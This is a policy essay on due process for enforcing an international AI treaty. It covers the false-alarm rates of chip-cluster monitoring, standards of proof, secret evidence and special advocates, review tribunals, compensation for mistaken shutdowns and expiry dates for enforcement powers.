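Speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Buzatu calculates that even 500 targets would need 125 to 250 hours of work if someone spent 15 to 30 minutes checking each one. A coalition enforcing an AI agreement would have only a few targets, so it could afford a much stricter rule:

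In the 24 hours before an attack, two analysts, neither of whom proposed the target, check what the site is currently used for, using new images and at least one other source. They also list the civilian services that depend on the site. If they cannot establish its current use, the attack does not go ahead.

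## Proof, review and remedies for mistakes

Chip monitoring would have the same problem as mass interviews of researchers: when violations are rare, most of the people it flags are innocent. Suppose an AI regime monitors 20,000 chip clusters and 20 of them break the rules. A detector catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented, since nobody has run such a system.)

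The detector raises 18 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, because it wrongly flags 1% of the 19,980 compliant clusters. Only 18 of the about 218 flagged operators, or 8%, have done anything wrong.

A second check helps enormously if it makes different mistakes. The table assumes that every check has the same error rates as the detector.

| Clusters flagged by | Violators flagged | Innocent operators flagged | Share of flagged operators who are guilty | Violators missed |
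|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |
| Two independent checks | 16 | 2 | 89% | 4 |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 16 | 100 | 14% | 4 |
| Three independent checks | 15 | Almost none | 99.9% | 5 |

Different checks often produce the same error. If a hospital group analyses ten years of old scans in a single batch, its chips will run at full capacity for days, and the readings from both a power meter and a network tap could resemble those from training. Adding a similar sensor to confirm the result may therefore achieve very little, and inspectors would do better to re-run some of the work.

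Each extra check also lets more violators through. Officials should therefore use further checks to decide whether to impose harsh measures, and keep watching operators who pass those checks. They have to expect a steady flow of false alarms. If the detector runs every month and its errors are random, an innocent operator has an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### How sure an enforcer should be

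An economist might set the required certainty by weighing the harm a shutdown prevents if the flagged operator is guilty (B) against the harm it does if the operator is innocent (C). If p is the probability of guilt, a shutdown does more good than harm on average when p × B > (1 − p) × C, so p has to exceed C / (B + C).

If a mistaken shutdown costs $150,000 and a justified one prevents $1.5 million of harm, p must exceed 9%, and a single alarm falls just short. But if officials value stopping a violation at $1 billion, the threshold drops to 0.015%. They could then justify switching off all 20,000 clusters without using a detector, since one cluster in a thousand is guilty. Anyone who counts expected lives saved from extinction will get an even lower threshold. The law should therefore fix the standard of proof for each measure in advance:

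| Measure | Cost of a mistake | Proof to require |
|---|---|---|
| A written question | Some staff time | One alarm |
| A challenge inspection | Days of disruption and perhaps exposed secrets | Specific evidence about that site |
| A shutdown of up to 14 days | Lost work and customers | Independent checks that make a violation more likely than not |
| A permanent shutdown | The business | "Clear and convincing" evidence, which US courts require before confining someone to a psychiatric hospital |
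| A prosecution | Prison | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including proof of what the accused knew |
| A military strike | Deaths and perhaps war | Conclusive evidence of what the site is doing now |

Two independent alarms would not be enough for a conviction, because about two of the 18 operators they flag are innocent. Prosecutors would need evidence about the particular person, such as messages or code.

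The International Court of Justice has applied a demanding standard of proof to states' justifications for using force. In 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged one of its warships, and claimed self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the court called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim.

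The MIRI draft sets almost the same standard of proof for very different measures. It requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for sabotage or an air strike. Alarms could be credible in the ordinary sense and still be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

### Evidence the accused cannot see

The best evidence of a hidden data centre may come from a spy or an intercepted call. Scher and colleagues point out that intelligence services share such material under a "third party rule", which forbids the recipient from passing it on without permission, potentially even to oversight bodies. The agency that ordered a shutdown might therefore be unable to show a judge the evidence for it.

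British courts deal with secret evidence in closed hearings. The judge sees everything, but the accused and their lawyers see only the open part of the case. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues for the accused in the closed part. After reading the secret material, the advocate needs the court's permission to contact the accused.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* examined how this worked for nine of the terrorism suspects Britain had detained without trial. Five lost this part of their case because the government had told them about specific purchases, documents and meetings, which they could try to explain. The other four won. Two knew the government accused them of raising money but saw no evidence linking the money to terrorism, and two knew little more than that they were accused of belonging to extremist groups.

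The Court requires at least that the accused know enough to give the special advocate useful instructions. If the open case consists only of general assertions, a decision may not rest solely or mainly on secret evidence. A company told only that it is "pursuing superintelligence" has no specific claim to rebut, whereas one told that "hall 2 ran an undeclared training job from 3 to 9 May" can produce its logs for those days.

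Later in 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this minimum to orders that restricted suspects' movements. The National Archives' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS* quotes the key passage, under which a hearing that falls short is unfair "however cogent" the secret case may be. The government then had to disclose more or give up the order, and in some cases it gave up the order.

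Courts may require less disclosure when less is at stake. Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011) describes a discrimination claim in which the UK Supreme Court approved a closed hearing. The Court also held that the claimant, an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance, had no absolute right to the minimum disclosure. But in 2010 the Court of Appeal required that disclosure for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial sector. An AI company facing a long shutdown is in a position more like the bank's than the officer's.

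Special advocates have been among the system's strongest critics. Nine of the thirteen then serving told a parliamentary committee that they could do very little in closed hearings without instructions from the people they represented. *Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010) reproduces evidence from three special advocates who described continuing difficulties after the House of Lords ruling. In an AI case, an advocate might see a secret heat image of a data hall but be unable to ask the site engineer, who might be able to explain it fully, whether a cooling pump had failed that night.

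An older Canadian procedure let the lawyer stay in contact with the accused after reading the secret file. The danger is that a careless question could reveal a source. But governments also overstate how much has to stay secret. When Bank Mellat's case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the judges reluctantly held a closed hearing at the government's request and found nothing in the secret material that affected the result. An AI law could allow questions under supervision:

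No court may uphold a shutdown, listing or penalty that rests mainly on evidence the affected person has had no real chance to answer. The special advocate, after reading the secret evidence, may send that person written questions once a judge has checked that the questions reveal no source. A government that will not disclose an adequate summary of the secret evidence may not rely on it.

The advocate would also need a security-cleared AI engineer, because few lawyers can tell whether a traffic pattern really looks like training.

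### Disputes under the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the draft, only a state can raise a complaint. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can turn to the Executive Council. The Council may demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action.

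A company cannot take part in this procedure. It could ask its government to complain on its behalf, but that would be useless if the government had shut it down at the Technical Body's request. Researchers who ask the Technical Body what counts as restricted research cannot appeal its answer.

The draft also has no independent reviewer inside the Technical Body. The Body has a Legal and Compliance division, but the Director-General can disband any division, and the Council can dismiss the Director-General. When monitoring reveals "worrisome" abilities in a model, the Technical Body can pause the model's training, or a whole class of training runs, without outside approval until it decides that continuing is safe.

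Scher and colleagues want short deadlines so that states will wait for a ruling before they attack. They have good reasons to keep the process small. Every extra judge could leak secrets, a violator could use appeals to gain time, and neither the United States nor China is likely to join an agreement that lets foreign judges overrule it on a matter of survival.

Those reasons apply mainly to disputes between major powers. A company gains no time by appealing if its chips stay off until the judge decides. Even between states, the procedure is not very fast. A large data centre could finish a forbidden run well within the five days allowed for an explanation, and the Council has no deadline. The United States and China could also veto any finding against themselves.

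The draft borrows much of its Article XI from the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out the Convention's encouragement to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Adding it would help states but not companies, which cannot bring cases there.

Mark and Scher call due process concerns about an American approval system for AI models "negligible", though they advise lawmakers to spell out when a developer becomes entitled to approval. The concerns may be negligible for a company that has never had permission to train a model, but a company that already owns a working data centre has much more to lose from a mistake and a better claim to a hearing.

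### Suing an international organisation

A company that sued the Technical Body in an ordinary court would probably lose before the judge looked at the facts, because governments usually give international organisations immunity from national courts. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights explained that this immunity protects an organisation from interference by individual governments. Without it, a court in Texas or Shanghai could order the Technical Body to hand over another country's data.

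Waite and Kennedy had worked for years at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt through outside firms, and they asked German courts to recognise them as agency staff. The courts refused to hear the claim. The European Court of Human Rights said it mattered whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and ruled against them largely because they could have gone to the agency's independent Appeals Board.

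The European Court does not always require an alternative remedy before upholding immunity. In 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity from a Dutch lawsuit by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to bring a claim against the UN. In 2016 an American appeals court likewise held that the UN was immune from claims by Haitians after its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN had refused to consider their claims for compensation.

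The UN's International Law Commission is trying to close this gap. The University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May. Fife's *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2026) explains that states are to respect immunity, but organisations "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of settling disputes with private parties. The guidelines are broader than the UN's own immunity treaty, which requires this only for contracts and other private law disputes, and those might not include an order to switch off chips.

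They are also fairly weak, because they are recommendations and only require an organisation to provide a procedure and try to resolve a dispute, without guaranteeing that it will be resolved. An AI treaty should therefore create the alternative remedy itself and make the Technical Body's immunity depend on it.

### Who could review the decisions

| Reviewer | Speed | Independence | Access to secrets | Power to compensate |
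|---|---|---|---|---|
| National court | Hours for an urgent order, often years for a final ruling | Strong in some countries, weak in others | Its own government's, rarely another's | Yes, but usually not against an international body |
| Ombudsperson | Months | Depends on budget and appointment | Whatever governments agree to share | None |
| Standing tribunal with emergency judges | Hours, if a judge is always on duty | Strong, if judges serve one long term | As much as the treaty guarantees | Yes, if the treaty gives it a fund |
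| Inspector general | Weeks or months | Weak if the agency's head can dismiss them | Very good inside the agency | None |

An ombudsperson is the easiest kind of reviewer for governments to accept because they can ignore the ombudsperson's advice. The UN Ombudsperson has nonetheless helped get many people removed from a sanctions list, but a company with no chips cannot wait a year for a decision. A reviewer who can only give advice also does not meet the requirements of European law for detention. In an earlier British case, the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel chaired by a senior judge was not a court, because the government could ignore its advice and the detainee had no lawyer in its proceedings.

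An inspector general, who audits an agency from within, is better at finding patterns than at helping one company. If most false alarms came from hospitals, the inspector general could notice this and have the detector changed. Inspectors general need protection from dismissal. President Trump fired about 17 American inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them.

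A standing tribunal is the best choice for urgent cases. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is a useful precedent. If a coastal state seizes a foreign ship, the Tribunal can order its release in exchange for a bond, and it normally rules within about a month. A separate chamber hears disputes over deep-sea mining, including some in which companies can take part directly. China has joined the convention that created the Tribunal, but the United States has not.

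An AI tribunal would have to work much faster, with judges on duty in several time zones. It could have jurisdiction over shutdowns, research bans and sanctions. Excluding disputes between the United States and China would make it easier for both to accept. National courts should keep their power to review what their own governments do, in case the tribunal fails.

### A mistaken shutdown in Pune

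Suppose a company in Pune, India, is using 2,000 H100s to analyse ten years of archived hospital scans with an existing model. This is legal, but it keeps the chips so busy that a power meter and a network tap both flag it. Officials mistakenly think the company is four-fifths of the way through a 10^24 FLOP training run. Such a run would finish in 28 hours, so they can't safely wait.

| Hour | What happens |
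|---|---|
| 0 | The Indian agency orders the company to save its work and pause 1,900 chips. The other 100 keep reading urgent scans, since they would need 23 days to finish the suspected run. |
| 1 | The company appeals on a short online form, and a duty judge takes the case. |
| 3 | The judge hears both sides by video. A foreign government has supplied a secret heat image, and the judge gives the company a summary: "Hall 2 has run at full load since Monday." |
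| 4 | The company says that hall 2 is processing the archive, and names the hospitals. |
| 6 | The judge keeps the chips off and orders an independent engineer to re-run 20 randomly chosen pieces of the work. |
| 20 | All 20 turn out to be scan analysis. |
| 22 | The judge lifts the order and gives brief reasons. |
| 24 | The chips restart from the saved work. |

If forbidden training had used even a fifth of the computing, the engineer would have had only about a 1% chance of missing it in 20 samples (0.8^20). The hearing would not have given a guilty operator extra time to train either, because the chips stayed off throughout. If the samples had been unclear, the judge could have let the company restart with an inspector in the building.

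### Paying for mistakes

The company in Pune has lost the use of 1,900 chips for 24 hours, or 45,600 chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that is $114,000. Staff costs and customer refunds add $40,000, for a total of $154,000, which the tribunal should be able to award within weeks.

American law has a model for compensating companies while an international body keeps its immunity. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a company harmed by chemical weapons inspectors can sue the US government, which may not plead its own immunity. If the company presents a plausible case that an inspector leaked or took its trade secrets, the government has to disprove it. The government can then try to recover the money from the inspector's country if that country was behind the leak.

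Parts of this law are too slow or too harsh to copy. A company seeking compensation for property must give a year's notice before filing in the main claims court, so that diplomats can try to settle the matter. The law also denies visas to the spouse and children of an inspector who leaked secrets, even if they did nothing wrong. An AI law could keep the right to sue but have the tribunal's fund pay first, and governments could dispute afterwards who should refill it.

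Individuals, like companies, need a remedy. In *A. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights found a separate violation because the detainees could not claim compensation in British courts for their unlawful detention. The Court's own awards were small, at most €3,900 each. An AI law should set a minimum daily payment for wrongful detention so that the amount does not depend on public fear at the time.

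Compensation also gives officials a reason to check their alarms. If they shut down clusters each month on the basis of a single alarm, they would make about 2,400 mistakes a year and owe roughly $370 million at the Pune rate. With two independent checks, they would make 24 mistakes a year and owe $3.7 million.

In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, on evidence that included a soil sample said to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence was soon in serious doubt. The factory's owner sued in two American courts, but both refused to decide whether the attack had been a mistake, because they considered it a question for the President and Congress. Although money cannot repair every mistake, a coalition that uses force should agree beforehand to pay the victims of a mistaken strike, since a court may not make it do so.

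### Expiry dates and public reporting

An expiry date ends a mistaken order or sanction even if nobody appeals it. Laws need expiry dates as much as individual orders and sanctions do, because a legislature rarely repeals an emergency power unless it has to vote on whether to keep it.

Even a vote on renewing a power may become a formality. Britain passed a "temporary" terrorism law in 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until permanent legislation took over in 2001. Expiry dates can still end a power when lawmakers have evidence that it is not worth keeping. The US Congress let the legal basis for collecting phone records lapse in 2020, after the National Security Agency had shut the programme down over technical errors.

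The MIRI draft has no expiry date. The Executive Council would hold a conference every three years to review how the agreement was working, but the agreement would continue whatever the conference concluded. By contrast, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons was to last 15 years, with possible five-year extensions. The NPT initially had a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

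Finke recognises that if the limits have a fixed term, AI developers can spend it preparing for a rush when the limits end. Lobbyists would also know when to apply pressure. A drafter can reduce both problems by making the cap on training last longer than the powers that enforce it. A legislature could then let the power to question researchers expire without also legalising larger training runs.

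Lawmakers need figures to decide whether to renew a power. Public reports should give the number of alarms, how many turned out to be correct, how long innocent operators stayed shut down, and how much compensation they received. These figures would not reveal where a secret site is. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already publishes detailed reports despite its duty to protect industrial secrets.

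Missed violations are much harder to count. In the example of 20,000 clusters, the detector misses two violators. Inspectors who visited 200 randomly chosen unflagged clusters would have only about a 2% chance of finding either one. They would learn more by secretly staging 50 forbidden runs, stopping each before it produced a usable model. If the detector caught 45 of the 50, its true detection rate would probably be between 78% and 97%.

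A renewal clause could make the vote depend on these figures:

> Each enforcement power expires after three years unless the legislature renews it by a recorded vote. At least 60 days before the vote, the inspector general publishes the power's error rates, the results of staged tests and the compensation paid. If the report is late, the legislature may extend the power only once, for 90 days.
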